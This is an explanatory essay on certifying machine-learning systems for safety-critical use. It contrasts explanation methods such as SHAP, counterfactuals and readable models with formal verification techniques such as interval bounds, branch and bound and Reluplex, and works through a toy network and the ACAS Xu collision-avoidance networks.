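# Explanations versus formal guarantees as the basis for certifying learned systems

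## Why learned systems are hard to certify

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Such systems can find a runway in a camera image, flag a shadow on a chest X-ray or answer questions in ordinary language. Where a mistake could injure someone, somebody normally has to judge the system fit before people use it. Certification is the formal version of that judgement, in which an authority, an accredited body or, under some rules, the maker itself declares that the system meets stated requirements. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers on the subject and used a stricter definition, under which a third party must give the assurance in writing. They concluded that no method yet existed for certifying machine-learning software by that definition.

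A certificate covers less than the word "safe" suggests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires an aircraft designer to show that each piece of equipment performs its intended function and that the design keeps the effects of any failure acceptable. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) applies the same test to learned systems. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey by engineers at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, similarly summarises the European rules as requiring avionics to do their job safely in all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. Certification therefore depends on someone having written down what the job is and which conditions count as foreseeable.

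Three parties have a stake in the result. The designer or manufacturer produces the evidence and stays responsible for the product. The FAA states that an AI system's designer and maintainer are accountable, not the system itself. An authority or an accredited body then examines the evidence. For aircraft, this is the FAA or its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). For medical devices in the United States, it is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends what documentation manufacturers should submit. In the EU, independent organisations known as notified bodies assess most devices that carry more than minor risk. Finally, those who cannot check the system themselves, such as airlines, pilots, passengers, doctors and patients, rely on the certificate.

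### How conventional software earns its certificate

Most airborne software is approved under DO-178C, a standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". An applicant who chooses it must meet every objective for the software's level and produce records that show this. EASA has the same arrangement and will consider an alternative if the applicant shows that it gives equivalent safety.

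The level is a grade from A to E based on how bad a failure would be. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, while Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet.

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when another aircraft will pass within 500 metres. Engineers turn that system requirement into a high-level software requirement to compare the predicted miss distance with 500 metres once a second and raise an alert if it is smaller. They break this down into low-level requirements for individual functions, and a programmer writes the code that makes the comparison. Engineers then test from the bottom up, starting with the single function at 499 and 501 metres, then the assembled software, then the whole system in simulated encounters. The process can be drawn as a V, with requirements and design running down the left arm, the code at the bottom, and the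 tests running up the right arm, each level with the requirement it checks.

Traceability connects the parts of the V. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that at Level A it runs in both directions. Every system requirement must lead to code and test cases, and every element of the code must lead back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement is "extraneous", and an inspector will record it as a fault even if it works perfectly. DO-178C also sets a criterion for how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For every decision in the program, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

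In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the argument for safety that DO-178C implies but never states. They found that for Level D software, the argument comes down to claiming that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Level C adds the low-level requirements, and Level B adds demands for independent checking. In many places, though, Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason why the listed evidence should be enough. They also point out that the argument depends on the system requirements being right, which a separate safety process addresses. So even for conventional software, the judgment that traced and tested code is safe enough rests a good deal on accumulated practice. An inspector can still find out why any given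 line of code is there.

Medical software follows much the same process under the international standard IEC 62304. The standard covers, in order, requirements analysis, architectural and detailed design, writing and checking individual units, integration testing, and system testing. Class A is the least dangerous software and Class C the most, the reverse of the lettering in aviation. To assign the class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail and considers what harm could result. The standard was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. In July 2026, the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, wrote that a second edition may not appear until 2029.

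### What training breaks

To build a learned system, developers collect examples, usually label them with the right answer, and choose the general form of a model. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, known as weights and biases, until its outputs fit the labels well, so no one writes the rule that turns inputs into outputs.

A toy network, small enough to work by hand, makes the consequences concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which can stand for two sensor readings on a scale from 0 to 1, and it computes:

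- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- m = h1 + h2 − 0.2

The network raises an alert when the score m is above 0. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This puts a bend in an otherwise straight line, and a large network can combine many such bends to approximate very complicated functions.

For the input (0.6, 0.4), x1 − x2 is 0.2, so h1 = 0.2, and x1 + x2 − 0.5 is 0.5, so h2 = 0.5. The score is m = 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the network raises an alert. For the input (0.1, 0.3), both expressions are negative, so both ReLUs return 0, m = −0.2, and the network raises no alert.

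Now suppose that training produced these numbers and an inspector asks why h2 contains 0.5. Training stopped at that value because, together with the other values, it fitted the examples, and a different set of examples would have given a different number. The 500 in the hand-written program, by contrast, came from the 500 metres in the requirement. Terrier (2023) draws the same contrast in *No Trust without regulation!*, noting that an engineer can justify any value in a conventional program from the initial requirements but generally cannot do so for a value in a neural network. Under a literal reading of the rule about extraneous code, every weight would therefore be a fault.

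The coverage criterion is also nearly worthless here. The two inputs above drive each ReLU both ways and produce both an alert and no alert, so two tests are enough for full MC/DC coverage of the toy network's code. An inspector can't tell from those tests whether the network is right at any third input. Developers of conventional software usually have to do a great deal of work to reach the same coverage.

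Size makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it, since the toy network has the same defect with only a handful of numbers. The FAA locates the problem in one step, the derivation of lower-level requirements. In ordinary engineering, the designer derives each of these from the requirement above it and can explain how. A learned system lacks this step because the trained model takes the place of the lower-level requirements. Engineers can still use the old methods to trace the code and the chip to the definition of the model and show that the hardware computes the model faithfully, but they cannot trace the model to what the aircraft needs.

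The requirement at the top of the V is also often incomplete. Vidot and colleagues give the example of runway detection. No one can write down every way a runway may look under every combination of weather, light and sensor bias, so developers rely on millions of images to complete the requirement. Each label gives the right answer only for its own image, so the developer has to argue that the collection correctly and sufficiently represents the operational design domain, the declared range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. Tambon and colleagues conclude more generally that a specification that used to cover only the code must now also cover the data and the learning process. Mislabelled or unbalanced data can also cause a network to learn unintended behaviour that the usual checks will not reveal. Failure analysis is difficult for the same reason, since the FAA concedes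 that an engineer may be unable to identify the ways a component can fail.

Some obstacles to certification apply only to certain learned systems. Zietsman puts much of the blame on non-determinism, where the same input can give different outputs, because it undermines any test that relies on repetition. This is true of language models that pick their words by random sampling, but not of the toy network or an image classifier with fixed weights. The FAA separates "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. A frozen model can go through assurance once per version. This is impossible for a model that keeps learning, and the FAA treats such systems as a research topic for now.

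Regulators and industry groups are still developing replacement guidance. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, took comments until March 2026, and had not responded to them by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Industry groups are drafting ED-324, a standard for learned components that replaces the V-shaped process with a W-shaped one. Zietsman gives its target date as December 2026.

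### Four kinds of evidence

DO-178C was never the only permitted route, so an applicant with a learned system may propose another. The FAA has explored one general framework, the Overarching Properties. An applicant would show that the defined behaviour is the desired behaviour (intent), that the implementation matches it in foreseeable conditions (correctness), and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Tambon and colleagues object that the framework is hard to enforce because it has no checklist. It also leaves open what would count as showing each property, and people disagree about that. The proposed answers fall into four groups.

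An explanation is information about how or why the system produced its outputs, for a person who has to check them, act on them or answer for them. Vidot and colleagues list four such people in aviation, namely the designer, the authority, the pilot and the accident investigator. They may well need different explanations. For the toy network, an explanation might divide the score of 0.5 between x1 and x2.

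With a formal guarantee, the developer gives the authority a mathematical proof that the model meets a written specification for every input in a stated set. For example, the developer could try to prove that the toy network raises an alert at every point within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.4), including points that nobody tested.

A statistical bound is a claim to the authority and the operator that the failure rate is below some figure, with a stated confidence, as long as the test samples resemble real use. To support this claim, the developer can count the network's errors without examining how it works internally.

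A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system during use. Its developer promises the operator, and anyone the system could harm, a safe fallback whenever a stated condition fails. A monitor on the toy network might switch control to a simpler rule if either reading left the range from 0 to 1.

These methods address different parts of the V-model. An explanation is meant to let an inspector once again find out why something is there. A proof restores the link between requirement and implementation, but only where someone has managed to write the requirement down. A statistical bound is based on measured results and does not restore that link. A monitor is a fallback for when the other three fail.

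### Three running cases

How much each kind of evidence is worth depends on the system, and three cases will serve for comparison.

The first case, a network for avoiding mid-air collisions, is the closest of the three to conventional software. According to the FAA, the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems replaces the scenario-based design of the older system, TCAS, with risk models developed through machine learning. Researchers have trained neural networks to do the job of ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. These networks take a few numbers describing the geometry of an encounter and output manoeuvre advisories. Terrier classes this as a formally specified application, because engineers have a mathematical definition of what the network should do.

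A chest X-ray classifier takes an image and returns a finding, such as suspected pneumonia. Nobody has a formula for pneumonia in terms of pixels, so the labelled images serve as the requirement, and the labels are often a radiologist's opinion. Engineers can still prove some things about such a system. According to Terrier, they can test mathematically whether its decision stays stable under defined disturbances, such as a change in brightness. But a classifier can pass this test by giving the same wrong answer with and without the disturbance.

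The last case is a general-purpose language model, which writes text in response to text and can draft a letter, summarise a patient's notes or write software. Its makers did not build it for a single task, so it has no single intended function for a certificate to name and no declared range of conditions against which to judge the test data. Developers usually adapt it to a particular use with plain-language instructions. Engineers can test source code objectively against its requirements because code has a formal syntax, which these instructions lack.

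## The case for requiring explanations

Most arguments for requiring developers to explain their systems start from the people who need explanations. A rejected loan applicant needs one to contest the decision, an engineer needs one to notice when a model is right for the wrong reasons, and an investigator needs one after an accident. Some researchers add that explanations can reveal potential failures that tests didn't cover. Supporters of these arguments disagree about whether describing a finished model from outside is enough, or whether the model itself should be simple enough to read.

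### Contesting a decision

After 2009, Washington, D.C., used a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing schoolteachers and fired some of them partly because of their scores. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain their dismissals. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) uses this case to argue that people in their position have a moral right to reasons. The right protects people's ability to have a say in the rules, adjust their conduct to them, and get mistakes corrected, which Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. The right applies to institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices.

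Evidence of unfairness is often not enough for people to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test that several employers used. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants don't have a relative with legal training. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected them because of their credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful proxy. Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to give both the rule and the reasons for having it. US credit law already requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. A patient whom a hospital turns down for treatment because of a risk score needs much the same explanation.

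The right rarely requires an account of how a system reached a particular decision. An Australian welfare algorithm, for example, sent false debt notices to many seasonal workers because it assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the algorithm had processed their own file. Vredenburgh would accept a similarly high-level description of a neural network, such as a simpler model that imitates it, together with free expert help in using the description. Where even that description would be too inaccurate, the right rules out opaque procedures that distribute serious harms or entitlements if people have no chance to learn how to comply. It allows rougher explanations when the institution is handing out benefits.

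Other philosophers reject the argument or narrow it. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming article, denies that such a right exists in most cases. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) object that an explanation helps people defend themselves only if it is true and can be independently checked. They argue that meeting both conditions makes open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way, less accurate. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right by itself, although legality, fairness or trust may justify an explanation in particular cases. Much then depends on how far requiring an explanation reduces accuracy. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the consumer group BEUC, treats the EU's new legal right as essential for redress.

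### Finding the wrong reason behind a right answer

The best-known engineering example is a research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients at high risk of dying, so that doctors could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each input a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

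Another program, less accurate but readable, learned from one of the project's datasets that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to send asthmatics home would have deprived them of that care.

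An accuracy test on the same hospital records would not have caught the problem, because the test patients had received the same care. If anything, removing the asthma rule would have lowered the score. The researchers knew several ways to repair the networks' handling of asthma, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, for the same reason. The researchers therefore used logistic regression instead.

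Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. According to the slides in Caruana (2022), the unrepaired pneumonia model is correct for a health insurer predicting outcomes under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. A certifier would therefore have to compare the reasons for the model's predictions with its intended use.

The example is a weaker argument for explaining neural networks. The researchers found the rule in a different model and inferred that the networks must have learned it too. They recognised the rule as dangerous only because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse.

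Chest X-ray classifiers can rely on features that have nothing to do with the patient's lungs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, cites a network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images, which identified the type of X-ray machine. Rudin thinks either a readable model or an explanation of the network would have exposed this reliance on the label.

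### Reconstructing an accident

An investigator needs the actual reason for a decision, and a plausible one may be misleading. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out that many explanations can fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them. They call an explanation introspective if it is drawn from the decision process itself, and a post-hoc rationalisation if it is constructed from outside. A rationalisation may satisfy the owner of a service robot that behaved oddly, but for forensic work they want an introspective explanation and an account of how the training data produced the model. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, its operators need to know where else it will make the same mistake.

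An investigator can replay the recorded inputs through a frozen network and print every intermediate number. This is literally introspective, but Sheh and Monteath regard it as useless for all but trivial problems.

The toy network is small enough to work through by hand. At (0.6, 0.4), both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so the score is (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.2, where x2 cancels out to leave 2·x1 − 0.7. Nobody can read networks with millions of weights this way, so researchers have developed shorter descriptions of them.

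### What the main methods compute

Feature attribution divides credit for an output among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The user first picks a reference input, called the baseline. The software then switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. These averages always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline.

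The toy network has two inputs, so there are only two possible orders. The table gives the scores needed to explain the alert at (0.6, 0.4) from two different baselines.

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Score with only x1 switched to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score with only x2 switched to 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Score with both switched | 0.5 | 0.5 |
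| **Credit for x1** | **0.7** | **0.65** |
| **Credit for x2** | **0** | **−0.45** |

From (0, 0), switching x1 adds 0.7 whether it is switched first or second, and switching x2 adds nothing. From (0, 1), switching x1 adds 0.6 if it is switched first and 0.7 if second, for an average of 0.65. Switching x2 subtracts 0.5 if it is switched first and 0.4 if second, for an average change of −0.45.

So x2 either played no part in the alert or counted heavily against it, depending on the baseline. Both answers are arithmetically correct, but they compare the input with different alternatives, and nothing in the network determines which comparison an inspector should care about. SHAP software often averages over a sample of background data, and the answer then depends on the choice of sample.

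The credits also don't show how the network behaves on nearby inputs. Each calculation uses the network's score at only four points, so another network could match those four scores and get identical credits but raise no alert at (0.59, 0.41).

The number of combinations doubles with every extra input. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data would give about 70 trillion, so practical tools approximate. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) describes one common approximation, Kernel SHAP, as flexible but computationally demanding. Gradient-based versions can handle hundreds of millions of points.

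A counterfactual explanation gives a minimal change to the input that would reverse the decision. In Rudin's example, a lender tells an applicant that they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Software can find such a change by searching outwards from the original input until the decision changes.

For the toy network, lowering x1 from 0.6 to 0.3 brings the score to exactly 0 and stops the alert. No change to x2 alone will stop it. But the smallest change that works depends on how size is measured. In straight-line distance, lowering both x1 and x2 to 0.35 is a smaller change, about 0.25 instead of 0.3. A loan applicant may also find one change much easier than another of the same size, and Rudin notes that the smallest change can differ from person to person. Unlike a counterfactual, Vredenburgh's proposal would tell applicants what generally causes people to repay loans, not just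 what would flip the model's output.

**Saliency maps** do a similar job to attribution, but for images. In the simplest version, software calculates how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. The same calculation for the toy network gives 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, as the simplified formula suggests. On a chest X-ray, a highlighted patch over the word "portable" would be a clear warning. A patch over the lung would be much less informative, because the map doesn't show what the classifier did with that part of the image. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph, one giving the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute, and they look almost the same.

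**Readable models.** An inherently readable model needs no separate explanation. A generalised additive model, for instance, gives each input its own curve, reads one number off each curve and adds the numbers up:

score = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

A variant called a GA2M adds terms for selected pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps. Caruana and colleagues trained one, with 46 single-input terms and 10 pairs, on 9,847 pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its age curve contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. The model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but here a doctor can see the term and set it to zero. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk too, perhaps because those patients also got early or aggressive care. The heart-rate curve revealed that staff had apparently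 entered every normal rate as 0.

The GA2M, which is readable, was the most accurate of the five models that Caruana and colleagues compared on this dataset. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

### Describing a model or replacing it

Vredenburgh would accept an explanation from a simple model that imitates an opaque one, but Rudin would not for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, so Rudin argues that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere and that its user cannot know where.

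An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

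Rudin offers a list of three learned rules as an alternative to COMPAS. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error.

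Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must always trade off. One proposed mandate would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim mainly to tabular data with noisy outcomes. Tabular data come in columns with a clear meaning, such as age or debt, and outcomes are noisy when two people with identical entries can have different outcomes. Noise tends to leave many different models with about the same accuracy, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If there are enough good models, some of them are likely to be simple. Image labels have little of this noise, since a picture of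 a chair always contains a chair, and Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language.

None of the three running cases fits this description well. The collision-avoidance network has few inputs, but it approximates a precise mathematical definition rather than a noisy outcome. The other two systems work on images and language. However, Rudin argues in the 2018 paper that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

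Even for tables, the evidence is mixed. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark, ranks methods by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head wins. A 400-point gap corresponds to an expected ten wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a popular way to train GA2Ms, scored 1292 at best, while the leading neural network scored 1569, so the network should win about five times in six. Elo ignores the margin of each win, but *TabArena* also measured it. On average, the best method on each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 6.4% less than the leading network.

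Opaque methods have since improved. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets, with large pretrained models in the leading places. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a model that matched existing pretrained models on 55 datasets. Each of its predictions is a weighted average of training labels, so an inspector can see which past cases counted, but the layers that decide which cases are similar remain opaque.

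Some evidence also supports keeping the black box. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box (AUC 0.917) with an additive model (AUC 0.900). Predictors built from the black box's explanations came close to its accuracy, which suggests that a user could keep the better model and still get a fairly good summary of it. This doesn't answer the COMPAS objection, because two models can make similar predictions from different inputs.

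Some of these "readable" models can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says that the two-input terms EBMs learn can be so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. There is also no single readable method that a regulator could name as the standard comparison. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. A company would probably have to try several to comply with Rudin's weaker mandate in good faith.

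### Explanation as structural inspection

Vinuesa and colleagues make the most direct proposal for certification, describing explanation as "an analogue to structural inspection". Aircraft makers test components on the ground and then fly the aircraft, and after a failure investigators can often work backwards to the cause. Vinuesa and colleagues want something similar for learned systems. They are mainly concerned about rare events such as mechanical failures and unstable flight conditions. Training data contain few of these, so a model can do well on ordinary tests and still handle them badly.

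Their framework has three parts. Experts would first compare the model's explanations with known physics, such as conservation laws, to see whether it relies on sensible features. They would then expose the model to unfamiliar and extreme conditions and check whether its explanations remain stable, which the authors say can reveal failure modes "long before they appear in conventional performance scores". Finally, they would treat inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model is uncertain. The certifier would still consider measured performance, but would move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", and regulators would have a record they could examine.

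The comparison with physics suits some systems better than others. In collision avoidance, an inspector could check whether mirror-image encounters lead to mirror-image advice. No conservation law applies to pneumonia, so an inspector of a model that reads X-rays would have to rely on medical knowledge. The use of inconsistent attributions is harder to defend. In the toy example, changing the baseline moved the credit for x2 from 0 to −0.45 while the network and its input stayed the same, so an inspector would need to hold the baseline constant before interpreting a change in attribution.

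Structural inspectors can also draw on measurements of how cracks affect strength. Someone would have to establish a similar link between unstable explanations and failures before a certifier could set a pass mark. Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and they want developers to test explanations for faithfulness and stability.

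## The case for requiring proved properties

A proof depends less on its reader's judgment than an explanation does. For example, the claim that the toy network raises an alert at every point within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.4) is either true or false, and an inspector who doesn't understand the network will reach the same verdict as its designer. Unlike SHAP's credits, that verdict doesn't depend on the choice of baseline.

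Supporters of proof care most about untested inputs. Developers of collision-avoidance systems have simulated 1.5 million encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that even this can't rule out faulty behaviour, because a network's inputs vary continuously. For example, the square of points within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.4) in each coordinate contains infinitely many inputs. A proof for the whole square covers all of them, including any an attacker would pick, and it holds however often each one occurs in service.

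An authority can also recheck a proof without trusting the company that supplied it. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues want regulators and consumer organisations to require guarantees before companies release learned systems commercially, much as standards already govern safety-critical software. They accept that an analysis can take from seconds to days, but a developer only has to repeat it when the model changes. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend formal verification only for safety-critical and security-critical uses, because of the computation it requires, and less computationally demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere.

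### What there is to prove

A specification for a network usually pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. The developer has to show that every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. For collision avoidance, engineers can write both conditions in terms of the aircraft. For example, if an intruder is close, dead ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

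Image classifiers lack such a specification, so their developers mostly fall back on local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i

Here each input (each pixel, say) may change by up to δ independently of the others. Katz and colleagues use this version. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also allow other distance measures, and they replace label(x) with the correct label so that a classifier can't pass by being consistently wrong. The largest δ for which the property holds is the maximal safe radius.

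Even a complete set of such proofs would give a certifier only part of what they need. Vidot and colleagues connect robustness with abnormal inputs, such as noise and sensor malfunctions, and say that robustness only partially demonstrates that a system performs its intended function.

### Bounding the score

The cheapest way to prove something about a network is to push ranges through it instead of single numbers. Let each input of the toy network move by 0.1, so that x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.3 and 0.5. Then:

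- x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h1
- x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h2
- m = h1 + h2 − 0.2 lies between 0.1 and 0.9

The score can't fall below 0.1, so the network raises an alert everywhere in the square. The calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

With a movement of 0.2, the same method fails. Now x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.6, so h1 can be as low as 0 and h2 as low as 0.1. The lower bound on the score is 0 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is too low to prove that the score stays positive. No input in these ranges produces that score, because interval arithmetic combines the minimums of h1 and h2 even though they can't occur together. For h1 to be 0, x2 must be at least as large as x1, while h2 reaches 0.1 only at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.2.

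Splitting the square along the line x1 = x2 repairs the proof. The expression inside h2 is positive throughout, so only h1 needs attention.

- Where x1 ≥ x2, h1 equals x1 − x2 and the score simplifies to 2·x1 − 0.7. Since x1 is at least 0.4, the score is at least 0.1.
- Where x1 ≤ x2, h1 is 0 and the score is x1 + x2 − 0.7. Both inputs are now at least 0.4, so the score is again at least 0.1.

The true minimum is therefore 0.1, and the alert holds across the larger square too.

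Verification researchers call a method sound if every property it reports as proved really holds, and complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. They can't certify a false property, but at 0.2 they left a true one undecided. For a certifier, an unsound method is much worse than an incomplete one, because an "unknown" only causes delay.

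### Straight lines and case splits

Splitting gets expensive in a large network, so the leading tools first try to tighten the bounds without it. The difficulty comes only from ReLUs whose input z can be either negative or positive within the region. If z ranges from l (below 0) to u (above 0), two straight lines enclose the bend:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. The lines record which inputs a quantity depends on, so they avoid much of the double counting in interval arithmetic.

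In the square of size 0.2, h1 has l = −0.2 and u = 0.6. Replacing h1 with its lower line, which has slope α, gives a score of at least −0.1 + 0.2·α. A slope of 0 gives the useless interval bound of −0.1 again, but a slope of 1 gives 0.1, which proves the alert without any split. The choice of slope can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds.

The slope of the upper line is fixed. If the specification also required the score to stay below 0.95, the software would have to split after all, because the relaxation gives a maximum of 1.0.

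| Method, inputs free to move by 0.2 | Lower bound on score | Upper bound on score |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slope | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Linear relaxation and one split | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Combining the two steps gives branch and bound. The software first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the software picks a ReLU that could be either on or off, splits the problem into those two cases, and bounds the output in each. It stops when it has proved the property for every case or found an input that violates it.

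Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2026, works this way. The alpha in its name refers to the slopes, which it tunes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step search for the tightest bound. The beta refers to how it uses the condition behind each split. In the case x1 ≤ x2 above, the box alone still allows the score, x1 + x2 − 0.7, to reach −0.1. But x1 − x2 is never positive there, so adding it to the score never raises it. The sum is 2·x1 − 0.7, which is at least 0.1, so the true score is also at least 0.1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tool does this kind of calculation on graphics processors and uses an exact solver for some smaller networks.

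### Exact solvers

An exact solver checks a property by looking for a violation. It writes the network, the allowed inputs and the negation of the property as one set of constraints. Any input that satisfies them all is a counterexample. If no input does, the property holds.

Once the solver fixes each ReLU as on or off, the constraints are all linear, and a standard method such as simplex can solve them. The toy network has two ReLUs, so there are at most four cases. For a movement of 0.25, the solver would return the point (0.35, 0.35), where the score is exactly 0 and the alert stops. This point also served as a counterfactual explanation earlier, and it sets the maximal safe radius at 0.25.

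A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off states, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a hard logic problem, into a question about a ReLU network. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly.

Their solver, Reluplex, avoids this in many practical cases by delaying the splits. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits only on a ReLU that it has repaired five times. In the experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

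### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex for the ACAS Xu networks. Developers had planned to store the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, but they worried about its size because certified avionics hardware has limited memory. A set of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

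The team wrote ten properties with exact numerical ranges. One requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying at roughly 1,000 feet per second or faster. The aircraft would close that gap in under a second, so the proved region is a small part of the encounters that matter.

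| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved |
| Intruder close ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proved |
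| Six further properties, each for one network | 6 | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 timed out |

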